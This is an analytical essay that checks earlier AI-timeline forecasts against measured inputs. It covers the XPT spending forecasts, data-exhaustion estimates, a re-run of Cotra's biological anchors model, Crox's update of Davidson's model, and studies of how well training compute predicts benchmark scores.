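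Critics of the forecasters have sometimes confused a lab's total computing budget with the cost of a single training run. A commenter on Hadshar's post objected that Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, roughly half of it as computing, and that even the most aggressive forecasts for the early 2030s came to only about a quarter of that half. But Microsoft's money was for all of OpenAI's computing over several years, and nobody had said that it would go into a single run. The investment was good evidence that a lab could afford a run costing far more than $35 million, but not that one would happen by 2024.

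Capital spending is larger still. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion in 2025 and planned about $725 billion for 2026. Most of this pays for buildings and chips that will last for years and serve many customers, and some of it is unrelated to AI. The 2026 plans are about 1,500 times the cost of training Grok 4, so comparing them with the XPT's $35 million would overstate the miss by about the same factor. On the tournament's own measure, the superforecasters' 2024 median was too low by a factor of about five if Gemini Ultra, priced at rental rates, was the largest run, and by more if a secret run was larger.

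A model that takes the compute of the largest training run as its input needs a forecast of that run. The model by Whitfill and colleagues depends on the compute that labs use for experiments, so it needs a forecast of a lab's total compute spending. Spending on data centres limits both kinds of compute but doesn't determine them, because a company can build more data centres to serve users without training a larger model.

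### Running out of text

The data shortage that XPT teams cited had careful research behind it. In the tournament's last month, Villalobos, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) finished *Will we run out of data?*, which compared the growth of training sets with the amount of text that people have written. They separated high-quality text, such as books, scientific papers and edited websites, from the rest of the internet. They concluded that developers would probably use up the high-quality text before 2026 and the low-quality text between 2030 and 2050.

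Villalobos and colleagues originally assumed that developers would keep needing high-quality text and that each text was useful only once. Later research undermined both assumptions by showing that models trained on carefully filtered ordinary web pages could match those trained on curated collections, and that models could keep learning from the same text over several passes. In their 2024 revision, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If trends continued, the largest training sets would reach that size between 2026 and 2032.

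The 2022 forecast was therefore wrong mainly about supply, because more of the world's existing text turned out to be useful than it had assumed. The stock of data is a less objective input than it appears, since forecasters have to decide which text to count, and that depends on how well models learn from it.

Errors in the estimated stock of usable text also move the projected exhaustion date relatively little. If training sets double in size every year, finding ten times as much usable text delays exhaustion by only 3.3 years. The tenfold range in the 2024 estimate therefore corresponds to a few years.

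The shortage had no visible effect on the spending that the XPT teams expected it to restrain. A developer with a fixed amount of text can still use more compute to train a larger model on it, generate new text with an existing model, or do reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes. The superforecasters who expected data to keep training runs small were relying on usable text running short and on developers having nothing else worth buying compute for. By 2025 the second assumption had proved wrong. The first was still unsettled, since most of the revised window of 2026 to 2032 was yet to come.

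## Biological anchors re-run with measured inputs

Ajeya Cotra expected far more spending than the tournament's forecasters did. In 2020 she assumed that someone would spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model, cost about half that. Yet her date for transformative AI now looks about twenty years too late, by Alexander's estimate. Because she published the notebook and spreadsheets behind her forecast, critics can replace her assumed inputs with measured ones and see how much the twenty-year error shrinks.

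### How much computation training would take

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, and when someone would be able to afford it. She started from the human brain, which she thought did the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

To allow for the limits of 2020 designs, she assumed a transformative model would need ten times as much, 10¹⁶ FLOP a second. That is only the compute needed to run the model, and training takes far more. As Alexander explains in *Biological Anchors*, GPT-3 would have taken tens or hundreds of years to train on the sort of computer that runs it.

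The computation needed to train a network depends on its number of parameters, the adjustable values inside it, because a larger network needs more data. Typical networks use 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter to process an input. Cotra thought that processing 0.1 to 10 inputs a second would be enough to keep up with people, who speak about 2.5 words a second and take about a quarter of a second to react. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She used about 30, which implies 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the connections in a human brain.

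She then calculated the training requirement:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute needed to run the network, 10¹⁶ FLOP a second, and P is its number of parameters. The formula K × P^α, fitted to experiments, gives the number of examples the network has to learn from. H, the effective horizon, is the length of each example, in seconds of experience at human speed. An example is about one word long for a network learning to predict the next word, but it might be years long for one learning to run a company, because it would take that long to find out whether its decisions had worked.

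Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. If it is one second, a total of 10³¹ FLOP implies 10¹⁵ examples, or about three per parameter. The same number of four-month examples would take 10³⁸ FLOP. These two totals are roughly the lowest and highest medians she gave for this family of estimates.

She saw arguments for both ends of the range. Networks trained on short horizons could probably automate, or make much more efficient, over 5 percent of paid work, such as customer service calls, routine coding and scheduling. The right reply to a caller mostly depends on the last few sentences, so the horizon is even shorter than the call. But natural selection shaped human abilities over generations that each lasted years. If a transformative model needs the same abilities and has to learn them in a similar way, its horizon could be years too.

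Cotra made three estimates with this formula, for short, medium and long horizons, and took three more anchors directly from biology. She weighted each of the six by the probability that it is the right guide.

| Anchor | What sets the threshold | Rough size (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain does from birth to adulthood | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network with very short examples | 10³¹ | 20% |
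| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network with longer examples | Between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network with examples of up to several years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation in all animals' brains over evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the anchors suggest | | 10% |

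The lifetime figure is 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Cotra reduced the probability of totals this low, since the training runs of 2020 were already close to them. For the evolution anchor, according to Alexander, she counted only nematodes, which are tiny worms, because all other animals together came to a rounding error. (He gives its size as 10⁴⁵, but her figure was about 10⁴¹.)

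Combining the anchors gives a very wide distribution. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander puts the gap between GPT-3 and the middle of the distribution at twelve orders of magnitude. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train, so the middle is about 10³⁵ FLOP.

### When somebody could afford it

Cotra forecast that the cost of the largest training run would rise from $20 million at the end of 2020 to $1 billion by 2025. It would then double every two years until it reached 1 percent of US GDP, and after that grow with the economy at about 3 percent a year. She expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years, partly because she hoped for new technologies such as optical computing. She also expected better algorithms to halve the required computation every two to three years, depending on the anchor.

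A simplified version of the model shows how these assumptions produce her date. It uses a single threshold twelve orders of magnitude away and a halving time of two and a half years for both prices and algorithms. Effective compute rises by 2.9 orders of magnitude by 2025 and then by about 0.39 orders a year. In 2042 a run costs about $400 billion, or 1 percent of GDP, and growth drops to about 0.25 orders a year. Effective compute reaches the threshold in 2051, a year before the median Alexander reported for the full model.

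Spending accounts for about 4.4 of the twelve orders of magnitude, and cheaper chips and better algorithms account for about 3.8 each. Cheaper chips matter, but they make up less than a third of the total. This weakens Nostalgebraist's complaint that the model mostly rested on the assumption that Moore's Law, the long-running fall in the cost of computation, would continue.

The full model gives a probability for every year because the threshold is a range. It estimates when a transformative model becomes affordable, which could be before anyone builds one.

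In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median to about 2040, with a 15 percent chance by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. Her main reasons were that a less capable system might count as transformative, that short-horizon training might be enough, and that AI had progressed surprisingly fast. She also listed reasons for delay, including regulation and the size of the investment needed. A lower bar and shorter horizons both reduce the threshold, which changes the mapping. She moved closer to current forecasts mainly by means other than raising the rate of algorithmic progress, the input that was furthest from later measurements.

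The new probabilities rise by almost 4 percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040 but by only 1 point a year in the 2040s. The limit on spending in her model could explain such a steep drop, because a company that doubles its spending on its largest training run every two years eventually reaches the most a country can afford.

### Scoring the inputs

Five years of data are enough to score most of the model's inputs, but not its threshold.

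| Part of the model | Cotra's assumption | What analysts have measured | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $20 million in 2020, $1 billion by 2025 | $4.6 million for GPT-3, about $490 million for Grok 4 | Right to within a factor of about four, and too high |
| FLOP per dollar | Grows about 1.3-fold a year | Grows 1.35- to 1.6-fold a year | About right, slightly slow |
| Length of training | Left out | Runs have become longer | Missing |
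| Algorithmic efficiency | Grows about 1.3-fold a year | Grows about 3-fold a year | Much too slow |
| Threshold | Middle of the range about 10³⁵ FLOP | Nothing yet | Cannot be scored |

The cost comparison uses publicly known runs. Cotra thought secret runs might cost two to eight times as much, which would cover the gap in both years. Her starting level was further off than her 2025 level, so she slightly underestimated growth. She assumed costs would rise fiftyfold, and they rose a little over a hundredfold between GPT-3 and Grok 4. Her forecast was good compared with the tournament's on the same question two years later.

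Cotra's effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year. If algorithms contributed a factor of 1.3, physical compute contributed the other factor of about 2.8. The measured growth was 10.7-fold, with a factor of 3.0 from algorithms and 3.6 from physical compute. On that split, algorithms account for 0.36 (77 percent) of the total shortfall of 0.47 orders of magnitude a year, and physical compute for 0.11 (23 percent). Since Alexander thinks she was close on both spending and chip prices, much of the shortfall in physical compute probably comes from longer training runs.

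The estimate that algorithms caused 77 percent of the shortfall depends on the measured rate of algorithmic progress, which varies with the task and the method. Ho and colleagues gave a range of 1.8- to 5-fold a year in 2024, and over that range the share goes from 56 to 84 percent.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives the 3.6 both as the expected growth of effective compute and as the measured growth of physical compute. That looks like a slip, but Cotra's assumptions give a similar number for effective compute. Spending that rises fiftyfold in five years grows 2.2-fold a year, and multiplying that by 1.3 for chips and 1.3 for algorithms gives between 3.7 and 3.8. The figure therefore fits 2020 to 2025, but not the later years, when she expects spending to slow and effective compute to grow only about 2.5-fold a year. Nobody has measured those years yet, so the 77 percent applies only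 to the first five years.

### What the measured inputs do to the date

Changing one input at a time in the simplified model shows how much each contributes to the date. In every version, the threshold stays at 10³⁵ and spending on a run never exceeds 1 percent of GDP.

| Inputs changed to the measured rate | Date |
|---|---|
| None | 2051 |
| Physical compute only | 2051 |
| Algorithmic efficiency only | 2035 |
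| Both | 2033 |

Faster growth in physical compute does not change the forecast date on its own. It brings the largest training run to the spending limit of 1 percent of GDP in about 2030 instead of 2042, but after that a lab's effective compute depends only on the size of the economy, the price of chips and the quality of algorithms. With Cotra's slow algorithmic progress, the date falls after the limit is reached in both cases, so the speed of spending growth doesn't matter. With fast algorithmic progress, the date comes early enough for spending growth to matter a little.

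Alexander says that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the model very close to current forecasts. In the simplified version, that one change removes 16 of the 18 years, which supports his claim. This result also shows why Cotra's good forecast of spending did little to improve her median. Hadshar calculated that the tournament's inputs, which include very slow growth in spending, move the median of Cotra's full model in the opposite direction, to about 2090.

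The re-run's date depends heavily on algorithms continuing to improve threefold a year. At that rate, they would cut the required computation by a factor of more than a million by 2033, for a task that nobody has yet trained a system to do. The date is about 2041 if algorithms improve 1.8-fold a year and about 2030 if they improve fivefold. The re-run also requires a training run that uses almost 10²⁹ physical FLOP and costs about $300 billion, roughly 600 times as much as Grok 4. In the 2025 update of a later model, by John Crox, energy begins to limit training at about the same size. If spending instead follows Cotra's slower path, the date is only two years later.

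Measured inputs account for most of Cotra's error without any change to her threshold. However, they move the model's forecast to the early or mid-2030s, while Alexander gives the corrected forecast as 2030.

### Davidson's model and the missing four years

Alexander's 2030 figure comes from a different model. In 2023 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy extended Cotra's model to include AI systems speeding up the research that improves them. According to Alexander, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

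Davidson's mapping gives the share of the economy's tasks that AI can automate at each level of effective compute, with tasks weighted by what people earned from them in 2020. A task counts as automated if companies would find it profitable to hand it to AI and could make the necessary changes within a year. Davidson thought full automation would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. In his central estimate, going from 1 percent of tasks to 20 percent takes two orders of magnitude more effective compute, and going from 20 percent to 100 percent takes another four.

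Crox started from the interactive version, which put full automation in 2040, and made two changes. He raised its growth in effective compute from about 2.5-fold a year to about 12-fold, based on Epoch AI's figures of four- to fivefold a year for physical compute and threefold for algorithms.

He also re-estimated how much AI could already automate, judging that late-2024 systems such as OpenAI's o1 could do 1 to 10 percent of AI research tasks. He chose 2.5 percent. Those systems had taken about 10²⁷ effective FLOP. He kept Davidson's gap of six orders of magnitude between 1 and 100 percent automation, which put full automation at about 2 × 10³² effective FLOP instead of 10³⁶.

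| Crox's changes | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Measured growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower threshold only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Using measured growth alone moves the forecast date about five years earlier, and lowering the threshold then moves it six more. If the threshold is lowered first, it accounts for eight years and growth for about three. Averaged over the two orders, the threshold accounts for about seven of the eleven years, so more than half of the change in date comes from the mapping.

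Crox's headline date of 2030 is the average of three scenarios, not one of the four dates in the table. He also varied the size of the gap across the scenarios, and in two of them he slowed growth to allow for the cost of enormous data centres. His central scenario reaches full automation in 2027 or 2028, the conservative one in 2035, and the aggressive one by the end of 2026. The aggressive scenario is almost certainly wrong, since less than three months of 2026 remain.

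Alexander writes that Crox recalculated Davidson's model with Epoch AI's numbers and got 2030. If he means this update, he omits that it also lowered the threshold, and the new inputs alone give late 2034. He may mean a different calculation, because his growth rates of 3.6 and 10.7 differ from Crox's 2.5 and 12, although he names Crox as the source and both arrive at 2030. The simplified re-run of Cotra's model gives 2033 with her threshold unchanged, so in both models the measured inputs alone give a date a few years after 2030.

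Davidson also had physical compute growing about 1.9-fold a year, much more slowly than Cotra did for 2020 to 2025. On Crox's figures, algorithms explain only about half of Davidson's shortfall in effective compute, compared with three-quarters of Cotra's.

It makes sense to use what 2024 systems can do in a new forecast, but doing so in an ex post test of an old one breaks the rule that such a test leaves the mapping unchanged. The estimate is also uncertain. Crox, who says it is hard to ground in data, relies on tests by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In one test, systems from mid-2024 performed about as well as a fairly good researcher working for half an hour.

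Still, his estimate provides an early test of part of a mapping, which Cotra's single threshold could not provide. With full automation at 10³⁶ and a gap of six orders of magnitude, Davidson's model has AI automating 1 percent of tasks at about 10³⁰ effective FLOP. Crox thinks systems with 10²⁷ could already automate more than 1 percent of research tasks. If he is right, the lower end of Davidson's mapping was too high by a factor of at least a thousand.

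AI automated the easy tasks sooner than Davidson expected, but the evidence so far doesn't show whether the hard ones will also come early, so his threshold for full automation may still be right. Crox lowered that threshold because he kept the gap between automating 1 percent of tasks and automating all of them at six orders of magnitude. If the gap is nine orders, systems at 10²⁷ can automate 1 percent of tasks and full automation still takes 10³⁶. Crox's conservative scenario widens the gap to eight orders, which brings the threshold back up to 10³⁵.

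### Was the threshold right?

Re-running Cotra's model with measured inputs rules out an error in her mapping only if the threshold was roughly correct. Alexander thinks it may have been. He notes that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that the model's estimates barely change if he keeps only the anchor he finds most plausible, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days. He also says the differences between anchors are small compared with the twelve orders of magnitude to be covered. He can't tell whether the anchors averaged out because the method works or because Cotra was lucky.

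The cancelling protects the median but not the probabilities for early years. The chance of transformative AI by 2030 depends on how much probability lies near the bottom of the range, and a high anchor can't correct a mistake there. According to Alexander, Cotra's model gave less than a 10 percent chance of a date as early as the current median.

How much the choice of anchor matters also depends on how fast effective compute grows. The short- and long-horizon estimates are seven orders of magnitude apart. Effective compute would grow by that much in about seven years at the measured rate, but in about 28 years at the rate Cotra expected once spending had reached its limit. So Alexander is right that the choice of anchor makes little difference if algorithms keep improving threefold a year, but it made a large difference in Cotra's original model.

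Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who now leads the AI Futures Project, calls the distribution of compute requirements the most subjective part of the model and the one that matters most to the final date. He got a median of about 2030 by combining Cotra's other inputs with a lower range of compute requirements. He says that making the distribution more extreme than hers can push the date as far into the future as anyone likes.

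At Cotra's own growth rates, effective compute reaches about 10²⁸ FLOP in 2030, so Kokotajlo's result implies a threshold of roughly that size, seven orders of magnitude below the middle of her range. His explanation and Alexander's each account for nearly all of the twenty-year difference. Alexander thinks her threshold was about right and her rate of algorithmic progress much too slow, while Kokotajlo gets the same date with her rate and a far lower threshold.

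At the measured growth rate, effective compute would have reached Kokotajlo's threshold of 10²⁸ in about 2025, yet transformative AI has not arrived. His figure was rough, and an event that arrives a year or two after a forecaster's median isn't much of a surprise. But either the threshold is higher than he assumed in that calculation, or the measured threefold algorithmic progress doesn't carry over fully to transformative AI.

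Alexander's main evidence that Cotra's threshold was about right is that the corrected date agrees with what informed people now expect. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because many of those people use models descended from hers, and the corrected date already includes a lower threshold if it comes from Crox's update.

He also tests the horizons against METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI systems can complete. Systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are making progress on tasks that take hours, so he rules out the "seconds" anchor. He doubts that AI needs to handle tasks that take years, since people can divide most projects into shorter pieces, and he questions whether the average employee stays at an AI lab for more than a year. He reports that the AI Futures Project guesses AI will need to handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months before it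 seriously speeds up its own development.

This mixes up two lengths. Cotra's horizon is the length of the examples a model learns from, while METR measures the length of the tasks it can do afterwards. Developers train language models largely to predict the next word, a task Cotra gave a horizon of about one token, and the resulting systems complete tasks that take people hours. If anything, that suggests short-horizon training goes further than she thought in 2020, as she argued in her 2022 revision. It doesn't rule out her short-horizon anchor, under which such training would produce a transformative model at around 10³¹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

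Nobody has reached that amount. Six years of growth at the measured rate put the largest runs at about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms. That is far above the lifetime anchor's 10²⁴, so that anchor, at least taken at face value, was wrong. On Cotra's original schedule, effective compute would have reached 10²⁹ in about 2033, and her model gave a little over a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by then. Its absence so far is therefore evidence against roughly the lowest tenth of her distribution and almost no evidence about the rest.

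The successors to her model have mostly stopped basing their compute estimates on brains. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project explained that it uses METR's time horizons to set the effective compute needed for an "Automated Coder". It defines an Automated Coder as a system so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Forecasters can check a mapping like this against every new system, which they can't do with a brain-based threshold. But they still have to extend a trend measured on existing systems to a system that doesn't exist.

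Cotra's anchors will get a harder test in about 2028, when the largest runs will pass 10³¹ FLOP if effective compute keeps growing at the measured rate. That will be enough to test the short-horizon anchor, which she gave a fifth of the total weight. On her original inputs, this test would not have been possible until about 2038.

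## How well compute has predicted capability when the true compute is known

A forecaster who blames the inputs for a missed date is claiming that the mapping from compute to capability would have worked with the right inputs. Nobody can check that yet for Cotra's full range of thresholds, but researchers have checked it for mappings that predict a model's benchmark score. They use models whose training compute they know or can estimate, so a bad spending forecast can't explain a wrong prediction.

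### From compute to loss to a score

Researchers usually predict a benchmark score from compute in two steps. They first use scaling laws to estimate a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word of a text, from the model's size and the amount of text it is trained on. Those two quantities also determine the compute, because training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A second curve then relates the loss to benchmark scores.

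Compute predicts a model's loss fairly reliably, but loss doesn't measure what the model can do. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) reports that its curves predicted loss well for training runs with 20 times as much compute as any used to fit them, even when some models had trained entirely on computer code and others on none.

Lukas Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, studied how loss relates to task scores. He used eight models of different sizes that OpenAI had trained while developing GPT-3, and their scores on eleven kinds of task, such as translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic. He rescaled the scores so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the best possible result, then plotted them against loss instead of size. All eight models had trained on the same amount of text, far more than the small ones needed, so a plot against size would have made the small models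 look too good and understated the gains from scaling.

On most kinds of task, scores rose at similar rates and almost in a straight line, and GPT-3 scored about as expected from the smaller models' results. The exceptions were arithmetic and unscrambling words, where scores stayed flat across the small models and rose very fast across the large ones, and a test designed to fool language models, where scores had barely begun to rise even with GPT-3.

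Finnveden estimated that near-perfect scores would take at least three orders of magnitude more compute, costing about $1 billion at 2020 prices. He thought five or six orders would more likely than not be enough, at a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion. He estimated that better algorithms and cheaper chips would reduce that to between $1 billion and $10 billion over the next five to ten years. He also pointed out that scores can rise steadily with compute but unevenly over time, because a lab can suddenly decide to spend more, as OpenAI arguably did with GPT-3.

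His conversion from loss to compute also had errors. His formula implied that OpenAI could have reached GPT-3's loss with a sixth of the compute it used. His compute estimates came out two to five times larger when he tried different constants from the same research. Neither error matters much to a forecast that spans five or six orders of magnitude.

Finnveden added PaLM to his graphs in 2022, and PaLM 2 and GPT-4 in 2023. GPT-4 was only a weak test of the forecast, because he had its scores on just a few of the benchmarks and OpenAI had not published its training compute. He also replaced his 2020 scaling law with the one from DeepMind's Chinchilla study. This made the graphs more accurate but changed the mapping, and an ex post test of the 2020 forecast would have to keep the old law.

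### Holding out the largest models

David Owen ran a stricter test in Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023). He collected results for 36 models of 11 designs, with training compute spanning five orders of magnitude. Some developers had used too much text for the size of their models and others too little, so he converted each model's compute into the smallest amount that would have given the same loss. He then fitted an S-shaped curve to the smaller models' scores and used it to predict the scores of the larger ones.

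Owen's predictions for MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, two broad collections of tasks, were off by an average of 6 percentage points when extrapolated across one order of magnitude of compute. If a benchmark rises 20 points for every order of magnitude, an error of 6 points corresponds to 0.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of two in compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that is an error of about four months, which few AI forecasters would consider large.

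The mapping in Cotra's model has to work over twelve orders of magnitude, though, and Owen's errors grew as he extrapolated further. Single tasks were also harder to predict than collections of tasks. He predicted more than half of the single tasks to within 10 percent, but some of his other predictions were badly wrong, especially for multiple-choice tasks. Still, his single-task predictions beat both guessing and a simple average of each task's past scores.

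Owen found that he could not predict far ahead from weak models alone. The early scores on an S-shaped curve are all close to the bottom, and many different curves fit them equally well. The steep part can come quickly, as it did on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Epoch AI (2026) reported that all the AI models tested by January 2026 had together solved only 17 of the benchmark's 48 private problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September on a corrected version with 43 problems.

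This problem is worst when forecasting a threshold for transformative AI, because if the capability is still close to zero, forecasters have no rising part of the curve to fit.

### Compute against the calendar

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and the research training programme MATS, compared compute with a much simpler predictor, a model's release date. They used 38 models and six benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics, science and following instructions. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next, then fitted it to the two oldest groups and predicted the third, and so on.

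They tried each predictor in three ways. One went straight from compute or date to the benchmark score. Another first predicted a model's Elo rating, which measures how often people prefer its answers to those of other models. The last first predicted a general ability score, a single number that summarises how a model does across many benchmarks. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, for the best models available at each time. (It is a root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses.)

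| Method | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the benchmark score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| By way of the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| By way of the general ability score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

A forecaster who knew only the date usually did better than one who knew how much compute had gone into the model. Pimpale and colleagues suggest an explanation. Among the leading models, a later date means both more compute and better algorithms, while a count of FLOP includes only the compute. The comparison therefore shows that physical compute alone is not enough to predict capability, which Cotra already assumed when she added a term for algorithms to her model. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all the models, including the small ones, compute did better than the date, with an error of 10.2 points against 14.6. Developers release large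 and small models in the same month, so the date doesn't distinguish them.

A forecast based only on the calendar date also can't be used to answer some of the questions people have. For example, it would stay the same if labs halved their spending. A forecast that maps compute to capability could change, so it can be useful even if it is slightly less accurate while the old trends last.

The largest error in the table, 19.7 points, came from a relation in which compute explained more than 91 percent of the variation in past Elo ratings among the leading models. The exchange rate models that Meese and Rogoff tested also fit past data well but forecast badly.

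The evidence is thin because there are few leading models and some test periods lasted only two months. Pimpale and colleagues also did not compare their methods with the simplest forecast, that the best score will not change, so it is hard to say whether an error of 8 points is good.

They then forecast scores on three benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a command line. Because companies no longer published the training compute of most leading models, they had to use release dates instead. They forecast that in January 2026 the best agents would solve 87 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and agents with a simple set-up would solve 54 percent.

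The 87 percent is hard to mark because the benchmark is faulty. OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 problems, chosen from those that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 percent of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. A programmer who solved every problem correctly but had the solutions to those 82 rejected would score only 84 percent. Some models may have scored higher on the faulty problems than they should have, since the audit also found that models had seen some of the benchmark in training. Because of these faults, a forecaster can be right about the inputs and how they map to capability and still miss the score.

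### A curve that was too steep

Sometimes the assumed relationship between compute and capability is plainly at fault. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) used 1,058 papers to estimate how much compute AI systems needed to reduce their errors on image recognition, translation and other tasks. It assumed that compute rises as a power of performance, where performance is one divided by the error rate. The estimated exponent was about 9 or 14 for the image benchmark ImageNet, depending on how compute was measured, and around 50 for both finding objects in pictures and picking out names in text.

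With a power of 50, cutting the error rate by a tenth takes about 190 times as much compute. Thompson and colleagues therefore projected that reducing the ImageNet error rate from 11.5 to 5 percent would cost about $100 billion. They projected that reducing the error rate on COCO, an object-detection benchmark, from 46.7 to 30 percent would cost about $1,000 trillion, several times the world's annual economic output.

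Thompson and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2022 with more papers. Their estimated cost of reaching the same COCO target fell to about $1 million, a billion times less than in 2020, and the cost for the ImageNet target fell to about $1 billion. Researchers had set new records between the two versions, so we can check what the 2020 curve implied those records would cost. The first cost column in the table interpolates between the published points on that curve, which are rounded to powers of ten, so its figures could be off by a factor of several.

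| Task | Best error rate in 2020 | Best error rate in 2022 | Cost of the 2022 record on the 2020 curve | Cost on the 2022 curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition (ImageNet) | 11.5% | 9.0% | $30 million | $1 million |
| Object detection (COCO) | 46.7% | 38.7% | $7 billion | $100,000 |
| Picking out names (CoNLL 2003) | 6.5% | 5.4% | $5 billion | $1 million |

Chip prices don't explain the gap, because both versions of the paper convert compute into dollars at about the same rate. Algorithmic progress explains a fair part of the 30-fold gap for ImageNet but very little of the 70,000-fold gap for object detection. Thompson and colleagues estimated that three years of better algorithms were worth ten times as much compute, or a factor of about 4.6 over two years. Even with the true compute, the 2020 curve would have forecast no improvement on COCO. By the 2022 estimate, the new record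 took about 10²² FLOP, less than the 2020 curve needed for the old record of 46.7 percent.

The original curve for object detection was too steep, and the revision lowered its power from about 50 to 16. The ImageNet curve, which was fitted to far more data, changed much less. For picking out names, the power is now estimated at 37, but that is based on only 12 systems and the power could be anywhere from 20 to 200.

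Thompson and colleagues can defend their forecast by saying that its condition was not met. They projected the cost of progress "along current lines", did not expect anyone to pay it, and argued that researchers would have to find much more efficient methods. Researchers did make progress at a far lower cost, so the warning was reasonable. But because the curve was given in dollars, it was easy to read as the price of better object detection. A reader who took it that way would have been wrong by several orders of magnitude, even with a correct estimate of what researchers would spend.

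Thompson and colleagues also warn in their revision that a curve fitted to one family of models can overestimate the gains from more compute. If a lab shrinks its best model and the small version performs very badly, the line between the two is steep, and extending it upwards can predict too much improvement. For example, extending the curve for NASNet, a family of image-recognition models, to the compute of one of the largest vision models gives an error rate of 6.85 percent, more than two percentage points better than the actual record. Finnveden's eight models were one family, and Ho and colleagues used families of Llama models to estimate how capability increases with compute, so either analysis might have the same problem.

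### Models that think before they answer

Nearly all the models in these tests got their abilities from pre-training. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 also gain from reinforcement learning and from the extra compute they use on each question. Pimpale and colleagues counted neither the reinforcement learning compute nor the compute used to answer questions, so they warned that their forecasts might underestimate the pace of progress.

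Since o1 came out, training compute and capability have sometimes moved in opposite directions. Epoch AI judges that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than it used to train GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 is the more capable model.

Meanwhile, progress got faster. Epoch AI reports a "potential acceleration" near April 2024 in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores using the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the later rate at about 15 points a year, 90 percent faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8. An update with data to September 2026 gives 14 points a year since September 2024, so the faster pace has lasted for two years.

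Epoch AI credits reasoning models with supporting the acceleration, but OpenAI first released o1 in September 2024, five months after the estimated turning point. An estimate based on a few leading models could easily be off by five months, or something else may already have sped progress up.

### Has the model lost its main variable?

One reading of these events is that forecasts based on training compute now leave out the most important factor. If GPT-5 can beat GPT-4.5 with less training, a forecaster who knows the training compute of the largest run in 2030 still won't know what the best system of that year can do.

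A model's abilities can also vary widely depending on how people use it. Pimpale and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple set of tools and a limit of 50 messages, and it solved about 33 percent of SWE-bench Verified. The best public system built on the same model, and so with the same training compute, solved 62.2 percent. Such systems usually use more compute for each problem, and their developers write instructions for the benchmark. The researchers forecast that the best set-ups would reach 90 percent in about March 2026 and the simple ones in January 2028. A mapping that takes only training compute would give the same date for both.

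Cotra's model estimates when somebody could afford to train a transformative system. If the system also has to run for a long time to answer each question, somebody might be able to train it years before anyone could afford to use it widely. Finnveden noticed in 2020 that the cost of use could be a separate limit. He marked the point on his graphs where a model would cost one cent for every word it read or wrote, about the cost of paying a person $10 an hour to handle fifteen words a minute.

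### Or did the algorithms improve?

The other interpretation is that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning count as algorithmic progress, because they reduce the training a given capability needs. On this view, GPT-5 had less physical compute than GPT-4.5 but more effective compute, so the forecasting model is still sound and only needs a higher rate of algorithmic progress as an input.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project told Epoch AI that his team had already used Epoch's index to work out the recent rate of software progress, as an input to their forecasting model. The threefold yearly rate in the re-run of Cotra's model comes from text-prediction results up to 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models. If the gains from reasoning models belong in that rate, the re-run should give an earlier date than 2033.

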